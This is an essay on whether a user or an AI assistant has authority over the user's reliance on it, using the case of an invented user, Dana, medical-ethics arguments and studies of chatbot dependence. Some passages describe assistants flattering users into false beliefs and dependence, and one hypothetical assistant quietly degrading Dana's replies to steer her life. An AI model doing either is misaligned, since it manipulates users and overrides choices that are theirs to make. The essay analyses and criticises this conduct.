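# Users' authority over their own reliance on AI assistants: knowing best and having the right to decide

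## How does knowing best differ from having the right to decide?

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Many people use one every day. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 10% of adults turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice. For a much smaller group, emotional attachment may be a problem. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use it in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it (cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

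An assistant that keeps a record of past conversations can form a view about whether a user's reliance is doing harm, and the user may disagree. Their disagreement raises the question of who is more likely to be right about what is good for the user, and the separate question of who is entitled to decide, whether or not they are right. Doctors and patients have long had similar disagreements, and much of the relevant philosophy comes from medical ethics and political theory.

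Dana, an invented user, is 34 and talks to an assistant most evenings about her job and her partner. The assistant stores notes on past conversations and can consult them in new ones. One evening she writes, "I rely on you a lot, and it's good for me." According to the notes from the past three months, Dana mentioned friends by name in the early weeks but now never does. She used to tell the assistant what she had decided, such as to turn down a project or skip her partner's office party, and now she asks it to make such decisions for her. From these changes, the assistant infers that her reliance is unhealthy.

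Nothing in the story fixes who is right. Dana may see her friends every weekend and not bother to bring them up.

### Reliance and unhealthy reliance

Reliance is regular use of an assistant for decisions, tasks or emotional support that the user would otherwise handle alone or with other people. It is unhealthy only when it leaves the user worse off. Researchers measure "worse off" in different ways, and each measure gives a different result for Dana's evenings.

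The narrowest measure of over-reliance comes from research on decision support, where people see an AI recommendation as they make a choice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of that research, describes a traditional view that people over-rely when they follow incorrect advice. Around 45% of the studies in the review define over-reliance this way. By that measure, Dana could ask the assistant about her manager every night for a year without over-relying on it, as long as the advice was correct.

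Emotional support has no clear equivalent of a wrong answer, so Nguyen and colleagues define overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. Dana's silence about her friends may suggest exclusivity, and her requests for rulings may suggest lost autonomy. But the researchers distinguish signs of overreliance from harm. In 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, they found at least one sign of overreliance in 63.2% and visible harm connected with the AI relationship in 10.5%. The real gap may be smaller, because a transcript can only reveal harm that somebody typed out. Some signs are also fairly innocent, including the most common one, treating the AI as a companion with experiences of its own. Such signs in Dana's conversations would give an assistant a reason to wonder about her,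 but not yet much reason to conclude that she is worse off.

A third measure is based on the person's own values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to grade 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Their reliance scale runs from using AI as one tool among many to being unable to function without it. On their account, something has gone wrong if people end up with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that go against what they care about. A high reliance score doesn't establish this, and neither does deferring to somebody or losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars once one has GPS. So it may be fine if Dana has stopped drafting her own emails, but it may be a problem if she has stopped working out what she wants from her partner. This measure is hard for an assistant to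 apply because, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, a person's authentic values usually can't be observed in a transcript.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of ways in which dealings between people and AI agents go wrong, has perhaps the closest description of Dana. Its entry on unhealthy dependency covers users who come to depend on an agent for emotional support, judgement or tasks they used to manage themselves. It also includes the concern that these users may become less competent over time.

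The assistant's inference therefore has at least two steps. It infers from the notes that Dana sees less of her friends and decides less for herself, then concludes that this is bad for her. Dana could dispute the facts, or she could accept them all and say that she likes her life better this way.

### Two kinds of authority

The word "authority" has two quite different meanings. Philosophers call the first theoretical or epistemic authority. A person has it on a question when her judgement is most likely to be true, so that others have reason to believe what she says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives a doctor's diagnosis as the standard example. When a doctor judges that a rash is shingles, her patient has a reason to believe it, but nobody has yet told the patient to do anything.

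A practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas give a minimal version of this idea, normative authority that concerns action rather than belief. For Dana's case, it is enough to say that someone has normative authority over a matter when she is the one entitled to decide it, so others have reason to comply even if her decision is a mistake.

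Most theorists hold that a legitimate directive gives a reason to act that comes from who issued it, not from its content. Many, following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, add that it also excludes certain other reasons from consideration. Suppose a manager tells an employee to log calls by hand. Typing would be quicker, but the employee no longer has to weigh that, because weighing it was the manager's job. If the instruction were to do something dangerous or immoral, however, the employee would still have to weigh that, since a manager's authority may not reach that far.

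Most people assume that adults have this sort of authority over their own lives. It doesn't extend to other people's lives (Dana can't order her friends to ring her). It also requires some minimum competence, though the standards for that are disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), intervening against the will of a person above that minimum for her own good shows her less respect than letting her make her own mistakes. The entry doesn't rule out that the intervention might still be justified.

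### The four combinations

Since the two kinds of authority answer different questions, a person can have both, or neither, or one without the other.

A patient meeting a hospital doctor for the first time often both knows best and has the right to decide. The philosopher Daniel Groll points out in *Medicine and Well-Being* that the doctor may have picked up her chart only minutes earlier. The doctor knows which drugs relieve pain, but the patient knows far better whether she would trade some alertness for less pain, and the choice is also hers.

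A patient can have the right to decide without knowing best. In the same essay, Groll discusses Horace Johnson, a forty-year-old man with diabetes and a gangrenous toe that could kill him unless surgeons remove it. A psychiatrist has found him eccentric but not mentally ill, and so competent to make his own decisions. Groll sees no real doubt that the operation would be best for him, since living without a toe is better than dying, and people don't need medical training to know that. But if Johnson refused the operation, the clinicians would still have to respect his refusal.

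His physician, Dr Garcia, is in the opposite position. She is right about the toe and has no right to take it off.

A busybody neither knows best nor has the right to decide. For example, a colleague who has met Dana's partner only once might tell her to leave him. The colleague would be guessing, and the decision would not be his even if he guessed correctly.

The assistant is in roughly the same position as Dr Garcia if its inference about Dana is correct, and the same position as the colleague from the barbecue if it is wrong. Better evidence about Dana's friendships could show which, but a further argument would be needed to show that the assistant has the right to decide for her.

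Dana and the assistant could also each be the better judge of a different part of the question, even though somebody has to make a single decision. Dana knows how her evenings feel, and the assistant can count, more accurately than she can remember, how often she has asked it to choose for her.

### Bob and Carl

The four combinations show that a person can have one kind of authority without the other, but not how her will should count when someone else has a view about her good. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, works this out with two patients who refuse the same treatment.

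Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. His doctor explains that placing the tube has minimal risks and substantial benefits. Bob understands her but refuses, because he does not think the surgery is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone agrees that the doctor may try to change Bob's mind but must not operate.

Carl needs the tube too, and refuses it just as firmly. But he is somewhat confused about where he is and why, does not adequately understand the risks and benefits, and holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. He has never been competent to make decisions, so there are no earlier instructions to follow, and a surrogate has to decide for him. Suppose the surrogate weighs everything and decides against the tube, and the deciding factor is how strongly Carl does not want it.

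Both men go without the tube. If asked why, the doctor and the surrogate could both answer that the man needs it but insists he doesn't want it. According to Groll, each man's will is decisive in a different way, even though the answer is the same.

Bob's refusal is a demand that only he has the standing to make. It settles the matter without being weighed against nutrition and survival, because the doctor has no business at that stage asking whether complying with it would be good for Bob. Groll calls a will that works like this structurally decisive.

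Carl's refusal still matters. His surrogate has only to decide what is good for Carl, and his wishes bear on that in two ways. First, operating on him while he resists may do more harm than the tube would prevent, and the problem is worse with treatments such as dialysis that need his continuing cooperation. Second, Groll favours the more contestable idea that getting one's own way can be part of a good life even for someone who falls below the threshold for making medical decisions. Together these considerations may outweigh everything on the other side. Carl's will is then substantially decisive, meaning that it prevails because following it is best for him.

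Groll then changes Bob's story so that the doctor treats Bob the way the surrogate treats Carl. She considers his wish as one component of his good, finds that it outweighs the rest, and tells him that she has decided against surgery because he does not want it. Bob is upset and replies, "It was not your decision to make!"

One might find Bob's complaint a bit fussy. He wanted to be left alone, and the doctor left him alone because he wanted it.

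Consider what would have happened had her sums come out differently. If Bob had minded the operation slightly less, or the tube had promised slightly more, the same reasoning would have told her to operate. He escaped surgery on terms that she set and could have revised. And suppose her sums always favoured the patient's wishes, so that nobody ever went under the knife unwillingly. She would still be treating as hers a decision that was Bob's. (What makes that wrong is a further matter; Groll's own explanation has to do with the low opinion of Bob's judgement that it expresses.)

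The case also affects what counts as paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines it as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent and only out of a belief that doing so will promote their good. Paternalism in this sense can be soft or hard. If a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, a soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. A hard paternalist would, at least sometimes, hold him back even if he knows.

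A doctor who leaves Bob's body alone does not obviously interfere with his liberty, so it is hard to show that she meets Dworkin's first condition for paternalism. Groll proposes a wider test: someone acts paternalistically toward another when she acts for his good and does not treat his will as structurally decisive. Groll would let others reserve the word "paternalism" for cases of interference, so long as they see that Bob's doctor has failed to respect him. By Groll's test, the surrogate also acts paternalistically toward Carl, but this is no criticism of the surrogate, because Carl's will isn't the kind that settles the matter.

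The wider test also covers people who have not formed any wish about the matter. Groll imagines Sabina, who secretly pays down her friend Ernest's debts. It has never occurred to Ernest that anybody would do this, so Sabina isn't going against his wishes, but she is still managing his life for him. An assistant that quietly gave Dana shorter and duller replies, to try to steer her back to her friends, would be managing her life in much the same way.

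### Why evidence weakens a claim and need not weaken a demand

The difference between Bob and Carl rests on an asymmetry between what people assert and what they require of others. If a neighbour says that the road over the hill is open, that is some reason to believe it. The neighbour's word counts for less when a driver coming down reports a landslide, and for less still when the traffic service lists the road as closed. Once it is certain that the road is closed, the neighbour's word counts for nothing. As Groll says, it makes no sense to say that a claim is known to be false and that someone's making it is still an independent reason to believe it.

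Demands are different, because it makes sense to say that a demand is a reason to comply even when complying will do no good. Bob's doctor can become more certain that he is making a mistake, but his refusal remains just as strong a reason for her to comply, because it never depended on being a good idea.

In many cases, an expert's word also seems to replace a person's other reasons instead of joining them. A patient who trusts her oncologist drops her own hunch rather than averaging it with the oncologist's opinion. But an asymmetry remains, because Bob's decision about the tube still has authority when he is wrong, while the patient defers because the oncologist is likely to be right. If she learned that the oncologist had been reading someone else's scan, she would no longer have that reason to defer.

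Bob's demand can also lose its force if he withdraws his refusal or turns out not to be competent. Its scope is limited too. Groll notes that a right to refuse surgery does not necessarily include a right to get it, since the doctor may have reasons for declining that have nothing to do with Bob's own good.

Welfare may still be part of why people have such rights. Perhaps competent patients have the final say because patients' lives generally go better under that arrangement, a possibility Groll expressly leaves open. He claims that, whatever ultimately justifies the practice, a doctor working within it may not reopen the question of what is good for Bob each time Bob says no. One of the main disagreements between sovereignty-based and welfare-based views is whether a practice that rests on welfare can forbid people to consider welfare in a particular case.

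### What Dana's sentence could mean

Taken as a report, Dana's statement "I rely on you a lot, and it's good for me" makes two claims, and the assistant should treat both as it would any other testimony. It can confirm the first from its own notes. It has to weigh the second against the missing friends and the requests for rulings, while allowing for how much Dana can see that the notes leave out. If the contrary evidence became strong enough, the assistant would have little reason to believe her. Doubting her then would not be disrespectful, since her friends and sister also weigh her word against other evidence whenever she tells them that she is fine.

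But people also use sentences of this form to settle things. If the assistant has just suggested that she ring a friend instead of talking to it, the same words mean something like "leave it alone, I've decided." As an instruction, the sentence is neither true nor false, so contrary evidence no longer counts against it in the same way. If the assistant weighed the instruction as evidence, it would repeat the mistake of Bob's doctor. Groll imagines Dr Garcia responding to Mr Johnson's refusal by promising to take it into account when working out what is good for him. Mr Johnson would rightly be baffled, because he was not supplying information.

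Often Dana will mean both at once: carry on, because it's good for me. Even if she is wrong that it's good for her, her instruction still stands. Bob also had a reason for his refusal, which was that the risk was not worth it. The doctor thought it a bad reason, but the refusal stood until Bob changed his mind. In the same way, the assistant can show Dana that she is mistaken, and she may then withdraw the instruction, but the assistant can't withdraw it for her. The case would be different if she lacked information she needed, since an uninformed choice may not bind in the first place.

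Dana's case has a complication that Bob's does not. Part of the evidence against her is that she now hands decisions over to the assistant, so she may seem to have given away her authority over her own reliance. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how a user's earlier exchanges with a language model can override what the user wants now, separates whether someone's reliance is appropriate from how much authority she has granted to the assistant. Dana may have granted a good deal of authority, since she asks the assistant to choose between two job offers and goes along with the answer. But whether to go on using the assistant in this way is a separate decision, which she has not asked it to make.

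### Two mistakes

Confusing knowing best with having the right to decide leads to errors in both directions. One error is to conclude that Dana is correct because she has the right to decide.

Writers can easily confuse knowing best with having the right to decide. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification of how they should behave, says the model should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of determining what is good for them" because users must live with the consequences of their decisions. The quoted words are about what users know, but the reason given mostly supports a different claim, that the choice should be theirs. Having to live with the consequences does give people a motive to judge well, but plenty of people with an excellent motive judge badly. A few lines later, *SIGMA* addresses the right to decide directly, warning against usurping a choice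 that is not the model's to make. It also calls for the model to give frank assessments even when they are unwelcome, and to make risks clear before respecting the user's choice. Those instructions only make sense if users can be wrong about matters that are theirs to decide.

An assistant that made this first mistake would agree with Dana that the evenings are good for her and present this as respect, although it had inferred otherwise. She would probably like the answer. But Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that showed moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions, so a user's approval is poor evidence that a conversation did them good. The assistant can respect Dana's right to decide without agreeing with her, just as Bob's doctor could have told him, "I think you're mistaken, and it's up to you."

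The second mistake is to treat proof that Dana is wrong as permission to override her. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, calls this the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, he imagined Caplan arguing that economists should have more votes because they know best about policy, and answered, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The argument lacks a premise that connects knowledge with power. The obvious candidate is that whoever knows best may make and enforce the rules, but few would accept its consequences. It would mean, for example, that whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else depended only on whether Catholicism was true. Estlund also argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that knowing what should be done leaves completely open who should be in charge.

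Estlund allows that expertise could support a claim to rule if the claim to expertise were acceptable across a wide range of reasonable views, but he doubts that any such claim would be. Some theories of authority separate expertise from authority less sharply. *Political Authority and Expertise*, by Peter, cites alongside Estlund's warning the philosopher Stephen Darwall's complaint that Raz's influential account fails to distinguish expertise from legitimate authority clearly enough. Both arguments are about states, which can fine and imprison people, and an assistant that shortens Dana's evenings has a much milder power. That might make the missing premise easier to supply in her case, but someone would still have to supply it, for instance by arguing that the harm to her is serious and the interference minor.

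Dana's error could also be used to argue that her judgement about her own life is too poor for her to be competent to decide, and so her will should count only in the way Carl's does. That may sometimes be true, but the evidence for it has to be something other than the bad decision itself. Groll observes that making poor choices can't be all it takes for a will to be defective, since Bob makes a poor choice too, and there would then be no distinction between him and Carl.

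## How well do users know whether their reliance is healthy?

Dana's claim that relying on the assistant is good for her is evidence only to the extent that she is well placed to know. John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason to think that people in her position are. He wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that even "the most ordinary man or woman" can know far more about how they feel and how they are placed than anyone else can. People also have a stronger motive to get the answer right, because their wellbeing matters more to them than to most outsiders. Outsiders must rely on general presumptions about what is good for people, which Mill warned may be false or, even if true, may not fit the person in question.

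The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg took up Mill's argument in *Harm to Self* (1986) and accepted it as a rule of thumb. An adult normally knows her own tastes, plans and appetite for risk better than an official does, so letting her choose normally serves her interests. But the rule has exceptions, and Feinberg did not base the right to decide on it.

Mill himself allowed exceptions. Discussing contracts that bind people for life in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he limited the presumption in favour of their judgement to cases where it is "grounded on actual, and especially on present, personal experience". That limit matters here because "it's good for me" can include at least five claims, and Dana's present experience bears on some much more than others. She may mean that the evenings feel good; that she uses the assistant about as much as she thinks she does; that it does no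 harm to her skills, relationships or mood; that her life would be no better without it; or that living this way fits what she cares about. She could easily be right about four of these and wrong about the fifth.

### How it feels

If Dana says that she goes to bed calmer after talking to the assistant, it has almost no evidence to the contrary. Her report is also quite ordinary. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared people who had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot with people who wrote in a journal about the same topics. The conversations improved people's happiness in the moment.

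Users find it harder to report on three months of evenings with an AI assistant than on one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative trial on this, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the versions for four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday. Some participants talked about emotional and personal matters and others about UK policy.

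In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. The relationship-seeking versions also improved people's mood more, by about 2.5 points per conversation on average, but this advantage shrank over the weeks. So if someone decided in the first week that she loved her evening conversations and hasn't reconsidered since, her judgment could be out of date.

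Kirk and colleagues also separated liking the conversations from wanting more of them. Each week they asked participants how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This sadness grew by about 2 points a week, while people's sense that the AI understood them fell by about 1.7. Liking and wanting rose together for 45% of participants, as one would expect of a pleasant habit, but for 23% wanting rose while liking fell. Someone in the second group may well infer from how often she goes back that she loves talking to the AI, and be mistaken about why she goes back.

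Still, the participants supplied all of this information. They knew how each conversation felt and how sad they were on a given Friday, but they could not easily have compared their answers across twenty sessions.

### How much and when

People are much worse at estimating how much they use their devices. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 106 results from earlier research. The correlation between reported and logged use was about 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most of this research concerned phones, the internet and social media, but there is no obvious reason people would be better at estimating their time with an assistant.

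The assistant's account should usually take precedence over Dana's on this claim, because the assistant can look up whether she wrote on four evenings last week or seven, and whether she stopped at ten or half past one. But its information is still incomplete, since she may use a second assistant at work or spend half of a two-hour session watching television.

A log can correct a user's estimate of her usage, but it is less clear how much the correction matters. If Dana thinks she spends forty minutes a night with the assistant and really spends seventy, she might hear the correct figure and be entirely happy with it. A mistake matters more when it leads her to overlook an effect of her use. If she blames her job for her tiredness, but the log shows that she talks to the assistant past midnight before every bad morning, the timing suggests that the late nights may be contributing.

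### What it does to skills, relationships and mood

To know how the assistant affects her, Dana has to judge cause and effect, and her experience in the moment is a poor guide to that. The best-known demonstration is a 2025 programming study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). The confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but even at the low end the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect.

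The tools have changed a great deal since. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and that newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks that late-2025 AI probably did speed developers up, but it can't tell by how much, because people had become reluctant to work without it. Dubach notes that between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held some tasks back from the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. A developer who says today that AI makes her faster may therefore be right. The 2025 result shows only that skilled people doing familiar work can feel an effect that is not there.

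A later survey hints that people can correct for this. When METR (2026) asked people in May how AI had changed their work, the median answer was that it made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the change in value of any group surveyed. METR suspects that they had in mind the earlier gap between felt and measured productivity.

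Dana's skills are harder to time than a programmer's. To find out whether her judgment has declined, she would have to make some decisions alone, and according to the notes she seldom does that now. She might feel as capable as ever only because nothing has tested her.

A further difficulty with relationships is that the conversations that do damage can feel the most helpful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Suppose Dana describes a quarrel with her partner and the assistant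 takes her side. She feels understood and doesn't apologise, and over the next week her partner is cooler towards her. She notices this, but has no particular reason to connect it with a conversation she remembers as kind.

However, *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the long-term effects of personalising language models, describes an experiment in which researchers varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, and people seldom adopted the badly justified advice. This tendency protects Dana against poor arguments, but less so against a well-argued case for what she already wanted to think.

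Some users also notice on their own that something is wrong. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted the troubles people describe having with chatbots into escapist role-play, pseudo-social companionship and compulsive pursuit of information. According to PsyPost, they drew on 334 posts and comments from 14 online discussion boards, in which users wrote that a chatbot dominated their thoughts or that they had tried to quit and failed. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes similar worries in teenagers' posts on Reddit. These people knew or strongly suspected that their reliance was unhealthy. But people who post about a problem have already noticed it, so the posts can't show how many others have the same problem without noticing it.

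*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández and two colleagues, 2025) questions the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, compared what researchers had measured in 12 studies of social robots and chatbots, ten of them peer-reviewed, with strict definitions of attachment and problematic use. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) sets out these definitions. Attachment in the psychological sense means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, exploring the world from the security they provide, and suffering when separated from them, which is more than fondness or frequent use. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or carrying on despite real harm.

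The reviewers concluded that the 12 studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The set was not exhaustive, and the team had to reconstruct the original literature search because its records had not survived. Some people may also be addicted even though the studies did not show it. Still, an assistant that told Dana she was addicted would be going beyond the science. The review offers her only limited reassurance, because a habit can leave a person somewhat worse off for years without meeting the criteria for any disorder.

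### What life would be like without it

Mill's limit applies most directly to this claim, because Dana has no present experience of life without the assistant. She can remember her evenings before she had it, but perhaps she had an easier manager then, or had just moved in with her partner. She could stop using it for a fortnight, but the result would take some care to interpret. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's sadness about conversations ending grew mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. If Dana missed the assistant badly for three days, this would show that she was used to it, but not yet that she was better off with it.

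Users can't observe how they would have fared without a chatbot, but researchers can estimate this in a randomised trial by looking at people who weren't given one. These trials still rely on self-knowledge, because participants report their own loneliness and mood. Participants only have to say how they feel this week, which is the kind of thing people know, and researchers infer the chatbot's effect by comparing the groups.

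The results so far are mostly small or null. In Guingrich and Graziano (2025), *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, people either chatted with Replika or played word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in social health, loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with other people, so it may have affected some individuals quite a lot even though the average effect was zero.

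Kirk and colleagues had far more participants, and they too found no difference in emotional health between people who talked to the warm versions and people who talked to the cold ones. The confidence interval ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which rules out all but a very small average effect. The topic of conversation made slightly more difference. After a month, people who had discussed emotional matters were 0.06 standard deviations worse off in emotional health than people who had discussed policy. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only a single conversation, however, those who discussed emotional matters had neither gained nor lost, while those who discussed policy had gained a little. The researchers suggest that people who have emotional conversations may miss a benefit they could have gained from discussing something else, though the researchers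 did not assign people to the two groups at random.

Software designed to support wellbeing may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish at several universities. Students with the app improved relative to those without it in positive mood, loneliness and belonging, but the standardised effects on loneliness and belonging were 0.03 and 0.04, which would have been too small for most students to notice.

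Studies that follow people who choose their own level of use report worse outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a four-week experiment with 981 people and over 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants largely decided how long to spend, and those who spent more time each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a Stanford-led team reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 that the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, especially those with few people to talk to.

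None of these patterns shows whether chatbot use causes unhappiness or results from it, because unhappy people have more to confide and more empty evenings to fill. Moen (2026), writing for the app company Veisund in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, describes the study that comes closest to separating the two, which followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. People who used social chatbots more were lonelier later, and lonelier people later used chatbots more. Both could be true of Dana. She may have started talking to the assistant because her friends had drifted away, and may now see less of them because she talks to it.

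If so, her own view would be especially hard to correct. On any given evening, she can only compare talking to the assistant with sitting alone, and talking to the assistant is better. She can't make the comparison that matters, with a life in which she had returned someone's call in the spring and now had plans for Friday.

### Whether it fits her values

Dana's authority looks strongest again when the question is what she cares about. If she says she values a quiet life over a busy social one, the assistant can't reasonably use its notes to contradict her. But people sometimes act against their own values without realising it, and Sharma and colleagues built their study of Claude conversations around that possibility. They call this situational disempowerment, a term that also covers the false beliefs and borrowed value judgements mentioned earlier.

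The conversations came from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. It also graded four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering in themselves but may make disempowerment more likely. One of these is reliance and dependency. On a test set, over 95% of Opus's grades fell within one level of a human rater's. This is a fairly lenient standard with only four levels, since a "mild" counts as agreeing with a "none".

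In its own account of the research, Anthropic says that about 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe reliance or dependency. This is a share of conversations, so it can't be converted into a share of users. "Severe" is the highest grade on the reliance scale, and Dana would probably fall a grade or two lower. The potential for disempowerment rose with the severity of reliance. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed. Most came from people who had some support but with gaps, and a few came from people with plenty.

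The team then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Although flagged conversations had higher approval overall, as noted earlier, users rated them below average when the transcript contained signs that they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me". Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average.

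People may recognise a bad action once its consequences arrive, but not a false belief. The comparison can't establish this, because the signs of a distorted action often included expressions of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. Those who acted against their values and never noticed would not have appeared in that group.

The same gap explains why the study could not confirm harm. The researchers saw only single conversations, not what happened in the weeks before or what resulted afterward. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They think these figures are probably too low, because a user who sends a message and loses a friend over it may not come back to tell the assistant.

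A user's approval of her own reliance is even weaker evidence that it is healthy if she formed that view in conversation with the assistant. But that does not entitle the assistant to answer the question for her. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI which replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering her, even if its intentions are good. If the assistant told Dana that she is really a sociable person who has lost her way, and she believed it, this could disempower her in the same way.

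### From the studies to Dana

People can be wrong about how much time something takes or saves and still be right about what it is worth to them. So we can't dismiss Dana's word just because people misjudge their screen time, programmers misjudged their speed, and users like being flattered. METR's developers misjudged their speed, but those who later refused to do certain tasks without AI may have had good reasons, such as finding the work less tedious. Likewise, Dana could be wrong about how long she talks to the assistant, and about whether it makes her more decisive, and still be right that she would rather spend her evenings this way.

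Most of the evidence that AI reliance is harmful comes from self-reports, so dismissing them altogether would mean discarding that evidence too. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of chatbots by relationship scientists, cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who thought more highly of the relationship reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms, and a survey of 404 people that linked longer sessions to self-reported loneliness through problematic use. Parry and colleagues found that questionnaires about problematic media use matched usage logs even less closely than people's estimates of their time did. That may be because the questionnaires measure distress or loss of control, which logs don't record, or because they measure these badly. Either way, it would be inconsistent for an assistant to trust users when they report a problem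 but distrust them when they report that all is well.

Another obstacle is that average results are hard to apply to one person. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would end up wanting the AI more while liking it less. When the conversations were also emotional, which is closer to Dana's case, the figure was one in 11. For someone about whom nothing else is known, the added risk is roughly 4 or 9 percentage points. That is a good reason for a company to consider how warm its assistant should be, but it is very little evidence about Dana, who was not in the trial, chose her own assistant and has used it for three months rather than the trial's one.

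The research supports trusting Dana's word more on some points than on others. It deserves a lot of weight on how the evenings feel and what she cares about, less on how often she writes, and not much on what her life would otherwise have been like. But a reason to doubt her on some point is not evidence that the opposite is true. An assistant that thinks she is losing her friends needs evidence about those friendships, and its own ways of getting that evidence have faults too.

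## When should an assistant's inference outweigh the user's word?

Even if Dana is a poor judge of how three months of evenings with the assistant have affected her, the assistant isn't necessarily a better one. Epistemic authority depends on which of them judges more reliably. This comparison bears only on what to believe, and how sure an assistant would have to be before acting on its belief is a separate question.

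### What the assistant can and cannot see

The assistant's main advantage is that it can compare Dana's messages from this week with those from three months ago, whereas she has to rely on her memory of how she used to write. Its developer can also compare her with other users, and might learn, for example, whether people who stop mentioning their friends usually start again. The assistant also has no embarrassment to overcome, whereas Dana may find it hard to admit that she no longer makes decisions alone, and a friend who had noticed might find it hard to bring up.

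That last advantage is smaller than it looks, because assistants tend to agree with users, which does much the same damage as embarrassment. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that could distort a user's beliefs and found that the most common mechanism was flattering agreement with what the user already thought. An assistant that has agreed with Dana all spring may well agree with her about this too.

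In some settings, inferring what people need works better than waiting for them to say so. Survey respondents, for example, seldom ask for help even when they need it. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people hard general-knowledge questions while sensors recorded their skin conductance and mouse movements. When a language model offered explanations at moments chosen from the sensor data, accuracy was 62%, compared with 41% when help was badly timed. The share of cases in which people needed help but weren't offered it fell from 50.9% to 22.9%.

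But each question in that experiment had a correct answer, and the system adjusted to each person, because the same behavior can be a sign of struggling in one person and a normal way of thinking in another. The assistant has something like a personal baseline for Dana, since she used to mention her friends and stopped, but it has no correct answers to check its inferences against.

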